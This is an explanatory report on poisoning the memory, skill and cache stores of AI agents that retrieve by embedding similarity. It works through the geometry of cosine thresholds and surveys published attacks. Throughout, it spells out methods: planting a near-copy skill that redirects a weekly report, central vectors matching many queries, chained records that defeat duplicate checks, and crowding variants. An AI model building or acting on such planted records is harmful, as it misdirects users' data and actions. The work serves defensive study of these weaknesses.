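# Poisoning the memory and skill stores of AI agents that retrieve by similarity

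## How agents store and look up memories and skills

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, using tools such as email, a web browser or a code interpreter. The model itself keeps no information between sessions, so developers give many agents a store, which is a database the agent can search for entries that it or someone else added earlier. Each entry is called a record. Some records are memories, such as a note that a client prefers morning calls. Others are skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular task. Still others pair a past question with the model's answer.

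An agent rarely has the exact wording of the record it needs, so the software around it scores records by their similarity to the current text and uses the scores to choose which to retrieve. Anyone who can add text to the store can exploit this by choosing wording that scores well. Memory poisoning means planting a record in a store to change what the agent later says or does.

### Embeddings and similarity scores

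An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar wording or topics get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model turns "send the weekly report to the finance list" into (3, 4), "email finance this week's report" into (4, 3), and "book a table for lunch" into (4, −3).

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

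cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Multiplying the lists for the two sentences about the report entry by entry and adding the results gives 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. The cosine is this sum divided by the product of the two lengths. Each list has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For the first sentence and the lunch booking, the sum is 3×4 + 4×(−3) = 0, so the cosine is also 0. A cosine of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle. Doubling every number in a list doesn't change its cosines, because they depend only on direction.

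Two texts can have a high cosine similarity and still contradict each other. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) compared an instruction to withhold a study drug from any participant with chest tightness to a version that began with "administer" instead, and found a cosine similarity of 0.9608. The score depends largely on wording, and changing one word is often enough to reverse an instruction, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly all of them.

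Software can use similarity scores in two ways. Top-k retrieval returns the k stored records most similar to a query, however low their scores. A similarity threshold, written τ, is the minimum score at which the system treats two texts as matching. Suppose four records score 0.91, 0.83, 0.42 and 0.15 against a query. Top-k retrieval with k = 3 returns the first three, including the poor match at 0.42. A threshold of 0.8 returns only the first two. If the best record in the store had scored 0.42, top-k retrieval would still have returned three records and the threshold none.

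With top-k retrieval, an attacker's planted record must rank among the k records most similar to the query, so the difficulty depends on what else the store holds. If the system uses a similarity threshold instead, the record only has to score above a fixed value, whatever else is stored. Many systems combine the two. For example, *EmbeddingsFilter* in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, accepts both a k (20 by default) and an optional threshold.

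### Decisions that rest on a score

The most familiar use of similarity search is recalling a memory. *Entity-Collision* (Deng, 2026) reports retrieval experiments on Engram, an open-source memory system for agents. Engram scores each record by cosine similarity and a conventional keyword score, weighted 30% and 70% by default, and returns the k highest-scoring records. A record that repeats the distinctive words of a likely question can therefore score higher on both measures.

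Agents look for skills in much the same way. *SkillComposer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each skill has a name, a description of when to use it, and a body with the procedure. Given a new task, the system retrieves the k highest-scoring skills, and the model picks one or declines them all.

A duplicate check compares a new record with the stored ones and decides whether to add, drop or merge it, or overwrite an old one. Developers want this check because agents that write their own notes produce many near-repeats. Adding a merge step raised SkillComposer's score on a customer-service benchmark from 73.8 to 77.5. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, tested agents that run machine-learning experiments on a loop and save lessons as skills. Compared with leaving the library alone, merging similar skills improved results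 by 2.2% on average, and deleting skills that the agent had stopped using improved them by 4.1%.

A semantic cache returns a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. GPTCache, an open-source example, is designed to reduce the cost and delay of calling a language model. It calls the model only when no stored question matches, and then saves the new answer. Attackers can exploit this because a matching question bypasses the model, which might have detected that the stored answer was wrong.

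The cutoffs for these decisions are mostly round numbers in a settings file. LangChain's *EmbeddingsRedundantFilter*, which removes repeated documents, has a default cutoff of 0.95. The other values below come from the code or papers of the systems described above.

| System | Cutoff | Texts compared | Result of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, redundancy filter | 0.95 | Two documents | Drops one as redundant |
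| Engram (Deng), on writing | 0.92 | A new record and the stored ones | Keeps the stored record and does not add the new one |
| Engram (Deng), later merging | 0.95 | Any two active records | Suppresses the one with lower salience (an importance score) |
| GPTCache | 0.8 of the scoring range | A new question and a cached one | Returns the cached answer |
| Autoresearch harness (Tam and colleagues) | 0.8 | A new skill and its nearest neighbour | Merges the two |
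| SkillComposer (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.8 | Two skills, averaging the similarities of name, description and body | Merges the two |

GPTCache's default setting of 0.8 is a fraction of the range of whichever scoring method the developer has chosen, not a cosine. The distance-based method in *Similarity Evaluation* subtracts the distance between two embeddings from a maximum of 4, so a setting of 0.8 requires a score of at least 3.2, or a distance of at most 0.8. GPTCache also scales embeddings to length 1 before it stores or searches them, and with the Faiss search library, which it supports, the distance is squared. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos, so a squared distance of at most 0.8 means a cosine of at least 0.6. A developer who reads the default as a cosine of 0.8 is therefore running a much looser cache than intended. According to the comment beside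 the setting, GPTCache finds no matches at 0 and accepts everything at 1, but the code does the reverse.

Even genuine cosine similarities are not directly comparable across systems, because each embedding model spreads texts out differently. A cutoff of 0.8 can be stricter with one model than with another. There is also no standard cutoff. Frias, who later audited how well such cutoffs work, found values from 0.30 to 0.95 in agent code.

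### From reading to acting

The store matters because an agent both writes to it and reads from it. For example, an office assistant might read an email that mentions, among other things, that the weekly report now goes out on Fridays. A model then writes a short note of what seems worth keeping. The software computes the note's embedding, compares it with those in the store, and runs the duplicate check if there is one. Depending on the result, it adds a new record, changes an old one, or does nothing.

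Some days later, a user asks the assistant to prepare the report. The software turns the request into a query, retrieves the records that score best, and places their text in the model's prompt alongside the request. The model acts on the whole prompt, for example by drafting a message, choosing a tool, or filling in an address. The agent can then read the result of that action, and the cycle repeats.

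Extraction can distort a memory even when no attacker is involved. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Mao and colleagues (2026) in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in a new one. The agent's notes sometimes stated the claim with more confidence than the user had. When the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

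The experimental agents of Tam and colleagues go through a similar cycle up to 100 times per task, but they mostly read their own results rather than outside material. At each attempt, the agent chooses whether to try a new approach, refine the current one or fix a fault, and a selection step picks skills from the library. The agent writes a solution, an automatic grader scores it, and a skill writer records any lessons. Unlike many agents in everyday use, these agents start each task with an empty library, so a bad lesson can spoil later attempts at the same task but cannot affect other tasks.

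### How outside text gets in

The simplest route is direct write access. An attacker who can edit the database, or who has permission to add to a shared store, can insert the record directly. As an example, Lin and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' AgentPoison attack (2024), in which the attacker plants records in the collection that the agent searches.

If an agent serves many users from one store and saves what it learns from each, a user can plant a harmful record through ordinary conversation, and the agent may later retrieve it for someone else. Dong and colleagues' MINJA attack (2025) does this using only queries, without direct access to the database.

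An attacker may not need to talk to the agent, because agents also save notes on the web pages, emails and documents they read. In Zou and colleagues' eTAMP attack (2026), the attacker changes a web page that the agent comes across during normal browsing. Lin and colleagues conclude that the attack surface includes anything that can influence what the agent stores, not just explicit commands to remember something.

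An agent is the only author of its skill library, the set of skills it writes and keeps for itself. But it writes those skills from experience, which an outsider may have shaped. MPBench (Dash et al., 2026), a set of tests covering four ways into memory, includes one in which the record of a task becomes a reusable malicious procedure. Labeling such a skill "written by the agent" would be accurate but would help little in deciding whether to trust it.

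Agents can also get skills from a skill registry, a public or shared catalogue of skills from many parties. *ClawHub*, the registry for the AI agent OpenClaw, lets anyone publish a skill if their GitHub account is at least a week old. Its search uses embeddings, and the agent picks up a newly installed skill in its next session. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, a skill's name and description come from a file that its author supplies. Authors therefore have considerable control over the text by which others find their skills. The registry runs automated security scans and, by default, hides a skill once more than three users have reported it.

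Two kinds of protection follow from this list of routes. Write control means rules, enforced outside the model, on who may add or change records and with what authority. Provenance is a log of who or what each record came from and the material it was based on. Keeping a store on one user's machine, closed to everyone else, is a simple form of write control that shuts out strangers with a database password and other users of a shared assistant. Text from a web page can still get in if the agent summarises the page into its own memory, because the agent has full permission to write there.

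The web-page route overlaps with indirect prompt injection, a better-known attack that hides instructions in material a model reads while doing a task, such as a web page or an email. The model may follow them immediately, for instance by forwarding a file. The instructions disappear when the session ends unless the agent has saved something from them. If it has, the injection has become memory poisoning, and the saved text can return in a different task weeks later, after the original page has disappeared. Lin and colleagues point out that a detector that checks one exchange at a time cannot examine the injection and its later effect together. A larger context window, which fits more text in a single session, does not by itself create the problem, because its contents also disappear unless something stores them.

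The delay also makes attack success rates harder to interpret. The rate is the share of trials in which the attacker's intended effect occurred, but researchers define that effect differently from study to study. A planted memory has to be saved, come up in a later search and then influence the model. Suppose an agent saves the text in half of all trials and acts on it in 60% of those. The success rate across all trials is 30%, but researchers who count only the trials where the text was saved can correctly report 60%.

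### The weekly report

The running example is a hypothetical company that runs one agent for several departments, with a shared store and τ = 0.8. The store holds the skill "send the weekly report to the finance list". Someone who can add text to the store plants a skill with almost the same wording but a different recipient. We assume the cosine similarity between the two is 0.96, about the same as between the drug instruction and its reversal.

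Suppose a user asks on Friday for the weekly report to be sent, and the request scores 0.88 against the genuine skill and 0.89 against the twin, both above the threshold. A system that loads only the best match will load the twin. If the system loads every match, the model has to choose between two nearly identical skills, and the 0.01 difference in score doesn't indicate which one the company wrote.

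A duplicate check that discards new records resembling old ones keeps the twin out if the genuine skill was stored first. If an attacker plants the twin first, the same check rejects the company's own version. If the check merges similar records instead, the combined skill might name either recipient, or both. A semantic cache that holds a wrong answer to "who gets the weekly report?" can also repeat it to everyone who asks something similar.

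Raising τ from 0.8 to 0.95 would not separate the two skills, because their similarity to each other is 0.96. It would also stop the agent from finding either skill for Friday's request, which scores 0.88 and 0.89 against them. The score is computed from the text alone, and the text doesn't reliably show who wrote it.

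## What mathematics says about a similarity threshold as a safeguard

In the weekly-report example, no value of τ kept the planted skill out while still letting the agent find the real one. The scores were invented, but the difficulty is general. A threshold tests whether two texts are similar, not whether a record is safe to use, and a few short arguments show how much similarity and safety can differ.

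### A key that has to collide

Programs often check whether two pieces of data are the same by comparing hashes. A hash function turns data of any length into a short key of fixed length. Cryptographers want a small change in the data to change the key drastically and unpredictably, which they call the avalanche effect. One strict version requires that flipping one bit of the input flips each bit of the output with probability 50%. A forger who wants a document with a particular key therefore learns nothing from a document that is almost right, because its key doesn't show that it is close.

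A semantic cache saves money only if it recognises reworded questions, so the embeddings it uses as keys must be similar for similar questions. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes these keys as fuzzy hashes and argues that the similarity that makes a cache useful also makes collisions easy to find. An attacker with a similar embedding model can check whether an edit has moved a text closer to its target. The paper's attack, CacheAttack, uses this to make texts with different meanings match.

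Suppose the model answers "who gets the weekly report?" correctly. To get a wrong answer into the cache, an attacker has to add something to the question to mislead the model. With a cryptographic hash, the longer message would have a different key, and users asking the plain question would never match it. With an embedding, the extra words may shift the key only slightly, so the plain question could still match. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, found that all three kinds of attack they studied combined a rewording of the target question, which attracts matches, with added content that produces the harmful answer.

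Zhang, Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how often a match is wrong. Take one stored answer. Let Pr[valid] be the share of incoming questions that it answers correctly, and let h, the hit rate, be the share for which the cache returns it. Then:

Pr[wrong | hit] ≥ 1 − Pr[valid]/h

Suppose a cached answer is right for 50 out of 100 questions, and the cache returns it for 60. At most 50 of those 60 hits can be right, so at least 10 of them (16.7%) are wrong, which matches 1 − 0.5/0.6.

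This counting argument holds for any matching rule, with or without embeddings. The bound is quite weak for honest records. If the cache returned the answer for only 50 questions, the bound would fall to zero, although all 50 hits could still be wrong. For a planted answer that is right for nobody, Pr[valid] is 0 and the bound is 1, whatever the hit rate. Raising τ can then reduce the number of people who receive the answer, but it will be wrong for all of them.

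### When the wrong text scores higher

A similarity threshold can accept a valid match and reject an invalid one only if the valid match scores higher. Otherwise, any threshold low enough to accept the valid match also accepts the invalid one.

Suppose a colleague's faithful rewording of the weekly-report skill scores 0.85 against the original, and an attacker's copy that changes only the recipient scores 0.96. At τ = 0.8 both match, at 0.9 only the attacker's copy matches, and at 0.97 neither does. Raising the threshold therefore excludes the harmless version first. Frias's drug instruction and its reversal scored about as high against each other as the attacker's copy does against the original.

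The scores of correct and incorrect matches also commonly overlap in ordinary traffic. *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) plotted these scores for 45,000 samples from a classification benchmark and found heavy overlap. The best cutoff varied widely from one stored question to another. *KGCache* (2026), which describes a cache for facts drawn from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts), compared reused facts with those that a fresh lookup would have returned. On one of two question sets, the reused facts differed from the fresh ones at every cutoff that produced any matches. The harm was small at the cutoffs finally chosen, where answer quality stayed within 1.2 percentage points of its level without the cache. An attacker, though, can choose which questions match wrongly and what answer they receive.

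An obvious reply is to give each record its own cutoff. Schroeder and colleagues do this in their vCache system, and they add an element of chance to deal with the overlap. Whenever the system calls the model, it notes how similar the new question was to the nearest stored one and whether the two answers agreed. From these notes it estimates p, the probability that reusing the stored answer is correct at a given similarity. If the operator allows an error rate of δ and p is below 1 − δ, the system calls the model with a probability of at least:

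((1 − δ) − p) / (1 − p)

For δ = 0.05 and p = 0.8, this is 0.15/0.2 = 0.75, so three-quarters of such questions go to the model. A fifth of the remaining quarter get a wrong answer, or 5% of the total.

"Correct" here means that the stored answer agrees with what the model would have said. In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of one small model, Qwen3-8B, at 19% on questions that require chaining four facts. A cache that reproduced its answers perfectly would be wrong on 81% of those questions and still meet the guarantee. The estimates of p also come from live traffic, which an attacker can add to. vCache does better than a fixed cutoff partly because it compares answers, while a similarity score between questions does not.

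### What the embeddings leave out

Zhang, Yao and colleagues distinguish similarity, which compares two questions, from validity, which also depends on the stored answer. In their example, two users ask, in exactly the same words, which mountain is the tallest in the Alps. The cosine similarity of their questions is 1, so they match at any threshold. If the cache has stored "the Matterhorn" instead of Mont Blanc, the second user gets the wrong answer.

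A stored answer can also become wrong without an attacker. In one case that Zhou and colleagues tracked, a change in the underlying facts cut the reliability of a stored shortcut from 100% to 37%. The questions had not changed, so a similarity score between them would not have changed either.

Information theory gives a more general version of the argument. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let V stand for whether a match is valid, X for the full text of both questions and the stored answer, and Z for the embeddings of the two questions. The software computes Z from X, so Z can't hold anything about V that X lacks:

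I(V; Z) = I(V; X) − I(V; X | Z)

The last term is the information about validity that the text holds and the embeddings don't. Suppose a genuine skill and a planted one differ only in the recipient, are equally likely to come up, and have identical embeddings. Someone who knows the finance address can tell them apart by reading the text, which gives one bit of information about validity. The embeddings provide none, so any rule that uses only them will be right half the time.

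Real embeddings of different texts are rarely identical, so experiments are needed to measure how much information they lose. Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested several rules on poisoned cache records, setting each to reject about 5% of valid matches. On the fluent attacks it handled worst, a plain cosine cutoff caught 24.0% of the poisoned records. A classifier that received both full embeddings caught 61.5%, and one that also received the embedding of the stored answer caught 76.3%. Much of the information that a cosine cutoff misses is therefore in the embeddings, and is lost when the software reduces them to a single number. A better comparison can recover that information, but not what the embedding model discarded.

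The same limit applies to the text. If a record doesn't show whether the company approved the recipient, that information has to come from another source, such as a provenance log.

Embeddings limit what a system can retrieve even when no record has been poisoned, so a missing record is not by itself a sign of tampering. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of different top-k results a system can return depends on the length of its embeddings. For example, if four records sit at the north, east, south and west points of a circle and the system retrieves the two nearest to a query, only four of the six possible pairs can come up, because the two nearest are always neighbours. No query retrieves north and south together. Real embeddings are far longer, but Weller and colleagues built a set of very simple queries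 on which even leading models failed.

### Chains of matches

Unlike equality, similarity doesn't carry over from one pair to the next, so A can match B and B can match C without A matching C. Take a threshold of τ = 0.8 and the embeddings A = (1, 0), B = (4, 3) and C = (7, 24), whose lengths are 1, 5 and 25. B matches both of the others, because the cosine of A and B is 4/5 = 0.8 and the cosine of B and C is (28 + 72)/125 = 0.8. The cosine of A and C is only 7/25 = 0.28, far below the threshold.

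The reason is that angles add up. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 36.9°, and two such steps in the same direction make 73.7°. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, derives the lowest cosine that A and C can have, given their cosines with B:

cos(A, C) ≥ cos(A, B) · cos(B, C) − √((1 − cos²(A, B)) (1 − cos²(B, C)))

When both links have similarity exactly τ, the right-hand side becomes 2τ² − 1, which is 0.28 at τ = 0.8 and 0.805 at τ = 0.95. Longer chains can drift further, as the table shows. The values are lower bounds on similarity, so the ends of a real chain may be much closer.

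| Links in the chain | Lowest cosine between the ends, τ = 0.8 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 3 | −0.35 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 4 | −0.84 | −0.23 | 0.30 |
| 5 | −1.00 | −0.63 | −0.02 |

Even at 0.95, five links are enough to connect two embeddings at a right angle.

Chains give an attacker another way to exploit a duplicate check that drops new records resembling old ones. At τ = 0.8, if A arrives first, the check drops B and keeps C. If B arrives first, it drops both A and C. An attacker who knows that two good skills are coming could first plant a bad record similar enough to both that the check drops them, even though they don't match each other.

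Merging raises a similar problem, and its severity depends on the merging rule. A system that adds a record to a group whenever it matches any member will put A, B and C together. If the system merges A and B first and gives the result their average direction, the cosine with C is about 0.57, so C is not merged. Many systems have a model write a combined text and then compute a new embedding for it, which could be closer to C or further away. Merging a group only if every pair of original records matches would stop the drift, provided the system keeps the original embeddings. It would not stop a near-copy such as the twin skill, which directly matches the skill it copies.

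### One record close to many

Suppose ten questions have embeddings of length 1, and every pair has a cosine of 0.6. At a threshold of τ = 0.8, no two of them match, but a vector in the direction of their average matches all ten.

To see this, add the ten embeddings together and call the sum S. For vectors of length 1, the cosine is the dot product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products. The dot product of any question with S is 1 for the question itself plus 9 × 0.6 for the others, or 6.4. The squared length of S is the sum of ten such products, 64, so S has length 8. The cosine between each question and S is therefore 6.4/8 = 0.8, exactly at the threshold.

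For n vectors with pairwise cosine ρ, the same steps give a dot product of 1 + (n − 1)ρ and a squared length of n(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Dividing the first by the square root of the second gives:

cosine with the average direction = √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

As n grows, this falls towards √ρ. With ρ = 0.6, an eleventh question would bring it just below 0.8. With ρ = 0.64 or more, one record could match any number of questions at a threshold of 0.8. A stricter threshold requires the questions to be more similar to each other. For one record to match ten questions, their pairwise cosines must be at least 0.79 at τ = 0.9, or 0.89 at τ = 0.95.

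Real questions are not evenly spaced. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, give an identity that covers this case. A vector's average cosine with the whole group, itself included, equals its cosine with the average direction multiplied by the length of the average vector. In the example, this is 0.64 = 0.8 × 0.8. The average vector is shorter than 1 unless all the vectors point the same way, so a question with a positive average cosine has a higher cosine with the average direction. For an unusual question at the edge of the group, that higher cosine may still fall below τ.

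Top-k retrieval is harder to exploit with a central record, because that record has to outrank others. If the store holds the ten questions and someone repeats one of them, the original ranks first, with a cosine of 1. The central record ranks second, at 0.8, ahead of the other nine at 0.6. Li and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a point at the centre is closer to most stored vectors than any other record is. They say the effect weakens in larger stores, in stores that cover many separate topics, and where embeddings vary mainly in a few directions. Their Black-Hole attack gets around the first two limits by planting vectors at the centre of each cluster instead of one at the centre of the whole store.

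### Raising the threshold

A higher threshold τ reduces false matches but misses more true ones. *GPT Semantic Cache* (Regmi and Pun, 2024) tested thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9 in steps of 0.05. Below 0.8, the cache returned more irrelevant matches, and above 0.8 it found far fewer matches overall. At 0.8, it answered up to 68.8% of questions, and more than 97% of its matches were correct.

Those figures don't carry over to other systems. Zhang, Yao and colleagues used a different embedding model and a stricter cutoff of 0.90, and found that only 15.8% of matches were valid among 63,796 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. On a set of search queries, the share was 14.2%. They counted a match as valid only if the benchmark had put both prompts in the same group, which may be a harder standard than Regmi and Pun's. Even so, the gap is too wide to treat 0.8 or 0.9 as generally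 safe.

Raising the threshold τ further brings a modest gain but noticeably fewer matches. *InstCache* (2024) reports a test of GPTCache on English chat prompts in which raising τ from 0.90 to 0.95 cut the hit rate by about a fifth, from 22.00% to 17.68%. The remaining matches still could not be relied on to mean the same thing.

How well a threshold stops attackers depends on how they word their records. When Zhang, Yao and colleagues raised the cutoff until it rejected about 5% of valid matches, it blocked 95.5% of records containing machine-optimised strings of odd words, but 24.0% of fluently worded ones. At τ = 1, almost only repeated questions match, and the Matterhorn answer still gets through.

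### From geometry to working attacks

The formula for a central record shows that a suitable direction exists, but not that anyone can write a text whose embedding points that way. An attacker who can insert vectors directly, as in the Black-Hole attack, doesn't need such a text, but most attackers can supply only text.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, calculated how often ideal vectors, placed at the centres of groups of target queries, would appear in the top ten results. They compared this with the results for passages they had optimised with full access to the embedding model. When ten passages targeted queries about a single subject, such as Harry Potter, the passages achieved most of the ideal vectors' success on every model tested. Queries on unrelated subjects were much harder to target. A single passage never reached the top ten, and a hundred passages did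 so for between 5% and 20% of queries on most models. These results are rankings, so they don't directly show for how many queries the passages would pass a fixed threshold. Copying an existing record and changing one word requires no optimisation, but the copy will mostly attract the same requests as the original.

Retrieval is also only the first step of an attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif planted passages hostile to Harry Potter in a chat application that searched the novels. The application retrieved at least one of the passages for 65% of test questions, and the model's answer turned negative for 35%. Geometry affects the retrieval rate. The rate of negative answers also depends on how the model uses the retrieved text, except in a semantic cache, where a match bypasses the model.

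## Tests of duplicate checks and merging

A duplicate check runs when a record enters the store or during later cleanup, without consulting the user. A planted record can therefore do harm before anyone retrieves it, by keeping out or displacing a genuine record. The attacker's gain depends on what the software does when a new record scores above τ.

In the weekly-report example, the twin has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the genuine skill, so at τ = 0.8 the check treats them as duplicates. The table shows four ways of handling that match and a fifth case in which the attacker avoids a match. Results marked "Reasoning" follow from the rule rather than from an experiment.

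| Policy | Attacker's move | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the new record | Plant the twin before the company saves its skill | The store refuses the company's skill | Software tests in Engram (Deng) |
| Overwrite the old record | Plant the twin afterwards | The twin replaces the company's skill | Reasoning |
| Merge the texts | Plant the twin before or after | The combined skill may name either recipient, or both | Experiments show that merging can change meaning; this attack is reasoning |
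| Keep the more important record | Plant a twin with a higher importance score | The store hides the company's skill | Software tests in Engram (Deng) |
| Any of these, but no match | Plant many variants that all score below τ against each other | The variants fill the search results | Crowding observed without an attacker; this attack is reasoning |

### Blocking and hiding another user's records

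Deng found both of the Engram problems while auditing the system for leaks between users. When a user saved a note, the duplicate check originally searched everyone's records. If Bob tried to save a note that matched one of Alice's, the software returned an identifier as though it had saved the note, but left it out of the searchable store, so Bob's later searches found nothing. Deng treats this mainly as a privacy problem, because Bob can find out whether Alice has a note on some subject by trying to save a similar one. The same fault lets anyone who saves a note first keep another user's version out of the store.

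Engram's later merging step suppresses whichever record in a matching pair has the lower salience (importance) score, so a high score now helps a record survive and arriving first no longer does. Deng warns that a user with high-salience records could erase another user's lower-salience memories by writing similar text. In systems where a model reads each record and sets its score, an attacker's wording could presumably influence the score too.

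Deng wrote five tests for this step, and three failed on the original code. Two showed one user's record suppressing another's, regardless of which user had the higher salience. The third showed a system record, which belongs to no user, suppressing a user's record. The fix skips any pair whose owners differ. It also examines up to 20 near neighbours instead of 5, because other users' records can fill the first five places ahead of a real duplicate. Merging still works within one user's records and among system records.

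These pass-or-fail tests of one program show that suppression was possible but don't measure how often it would occur. The fix also requires every record to have the correct owner. Deng found that when a model distilled facts from Alice's notes, Engram saved them without an owner, so everyone could read them. One added line of code now copies the owner from the original note. Even with correct owners, the fix doesn't protect against notes that Alice's own agent makes from an attacker's web page.

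Overwriting is harder to give up than dropping, because facts change and a store needs some way to accept corrections. *SLICE-Mem* (2026) describes a memory system that uses both policies and requires more than high cosine similarity for each. Two event records count as duplicates only if they concern the same event and share a source or an explicit date. The system then keeps the earlier record and marks the later one redundant. It marks an old record outdated only when a record from a later message explicitly corrects an event or reports an identifiable change. It never rewrites the text of either record, so an administrator could still recover the old version. These conditions would stop many accidental replacements, but not an attacker who writes that the weekly report goes to a new address from now on, because a genuine change would look the same.

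### Crowding below the threshold

The fifth row of the table relies on a difference between retrieval, which compares records with a request, and the duplicate check, which compares records with each other. Several records can all be close to the request without being very close to one another.

If several variants each have a cosine of c with Friday's request and differ from it in unrelated directions, the cosine between any two variants is c². With c = 0.89, that is 0.792, just under the threshold of 0.8. The genuine skill scores 0.88 against the request, so if it also differs in an unrelated direction, its cosine with each variant is 0.88 × 0.89 = 0.783. The duplicate check therefore admits every variant, and they all outrank the genuine skill. Embeddings of 384 numbers, a common length, allow up to 382 such variants, and five are enough to fill the results of a top-5 search.

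This works whenever c² is below τ, so the variants can score up to about 0.89 against the request at τ = 0.8, and up to about 0.97 at τ = 0.95. Raising the threshold therefore makes crowding easier, but makes it harder to block a genuine record with a loose imitation. As with the central record, an attacker would still have to find texts that produce such vectors.

Crowding also happens without an attacker. *MemX* (2026) describes a memory system tested on stores of up to 1,014 records, many of them written from templates. Without a step to remove near-repeats, the top five results for questions about procedures were all variants on one topic. MemX now returns only the highest-scoring record for each combination of type and tags. That prevents crowding, but if the twin has the same tags as the genuine skill, it would remove the genuine skill from the results by scoring just 0.01 higher.

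Deng describes a more extreme version in Engram. The software collected the best candidates from all users' records, then removed those the searcher was not allowed to see. If Bob's notes filled the candidate list, Alice's search came back empty even though she had a matching note. Filtering by owner before ranking fixed this.

Retrieving more records to counter crowding can make answers worse. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports that in tests without poisoned records, accuracy fell from 74.2% with 15 retrieved records to 67.7% with 30 and 61.3% with 50.

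### An audit of cutoffs in use

All these policies assume that a high score means two texts agree. Frias tested that assumption with a design that separates meaning from wording. Each original instruction has four variants, which either keep or reverse its meaning and use either close or different wording. For "send the weekly report to the finance list", they might look like this:

| | Close wording | Different wording |
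|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Send the weekly report to the finance mailing list | Finance should get this week's figures by email |
| Opposite meaning | Never send the weekly report to the finance list | Keep this week's figures away from finance |

Frias used 20 original instructions, split between two tasks, to make 80 pairs. The tasks were to tell whether two hypotheses were distinct and whether a constraint had survived rewriting. Nine configurations of seven embedding models scored every pair.

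The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with opposite meanings. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the opposites always score higher. Frias first compared opposite-meaning pairs that had similar wording with same-meaning pairs that had different wording, which is how people tend to write test cases. The AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and at most 0.04 in the others. When the wording was balanced, AUROC ranged from 0.440 to 0.815.

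The embeddings therefore held more information about meaning than the first comparison suggested. The two strongest configurations reached 0.79 to 0.90 on the hardest contrast, where reversals and paraphrases shared the same number of words with the original. But attackers don't have to keep the word overlap equal, so the first comparison is closer to the conditions of an attack.

A fixed cutoff also discards much of the information the better models capture. The best cutoff for closely worded pairs differed from the best one for differently worded pairs by 0.11 to 0.56, and software can't identify the kind of pair from the cosine alone. Frias tested five cutoffs taken from shipped software or vendors' advice. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on agreeing and disagreeing pairs, never exceeded 0.700, and its median was 0.525, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

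The audit also tested a guard in a working system that was meant to flag rewritten instructions that had drifted from the original. It flagged none of 56 edits that changed the meaning, because it required a cosine below 0.60 and the lowest score among the edits was 0.832. The reversed drug instruction, one of the 56, scored 0.9608. The guard also passed all 15 faithful rewrites. Even a cutoff tuned on the test data reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.58. The scores were least informative for edits that weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity, and were closer to chance for reversals with "not".

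When run on Frias's pairs at its default cutoff, LangChain's redundancy filter dropped the disagreeing document between 20% and 90% of the time. An agent that receives documents through such a filter might never learn that its sources conflict. Frias found no test in the test suites of the four software components in which two texts shared their wording but stated opposite decisions.

Three repairs worked poorly on texts from a separate authoring session. Switching the guard to the best embedding model gave a balanced accuracy of 0.433. A rule that combined cosine similarity with the share of words in common scored 0.750 on the data used to fit it and 0.533 on the new texts. A language-inference model, which judges whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, fell from an AUROC of 0.831 to 0.533. The second result is the most instructive because a team that tested the rule only on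 its own examples would probably have shipped it.

The audit is small, with 10 pairs per task in each cell of the design. One person labelled the pairs, and a single model generated the texts in one narrow style. Frias examined one deployed system from end to end. The guard still failed on its own test cases, but the percentages may not hold for other kinds of text. The audit included no attacker, and the guard failed on ordinary edits of one word or phrase.

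### How merging changes what a record claims

Merging two texts may not be safer than discarding one of them, because software or a model writes the result. *Agentsensus* (2026) describes a shared memory for characters in simulated stories, in which a model decides whether two records are equivalent and the store keeps the shorter text. Among merges whose discarded text survived in a log, the kept text had lost a named character in 30% and the person who gave the order in 12%. A manual check of 147 merges found five that had combined different events, and the system had no way to undo them. For the weekly report, losing the person who gave the order would remove the only evidence that finance had approved the recipient.

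Repeated rewriting adds to the damage. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 began with 19 visual puzzles that it could solve every time without a memory. It updated a set of lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. Writing the lessons in a single pass over all the solutions caused no such drop, which suggests that the repeated rewriting was the cause. An attacker's record in such a store adds another source of error.

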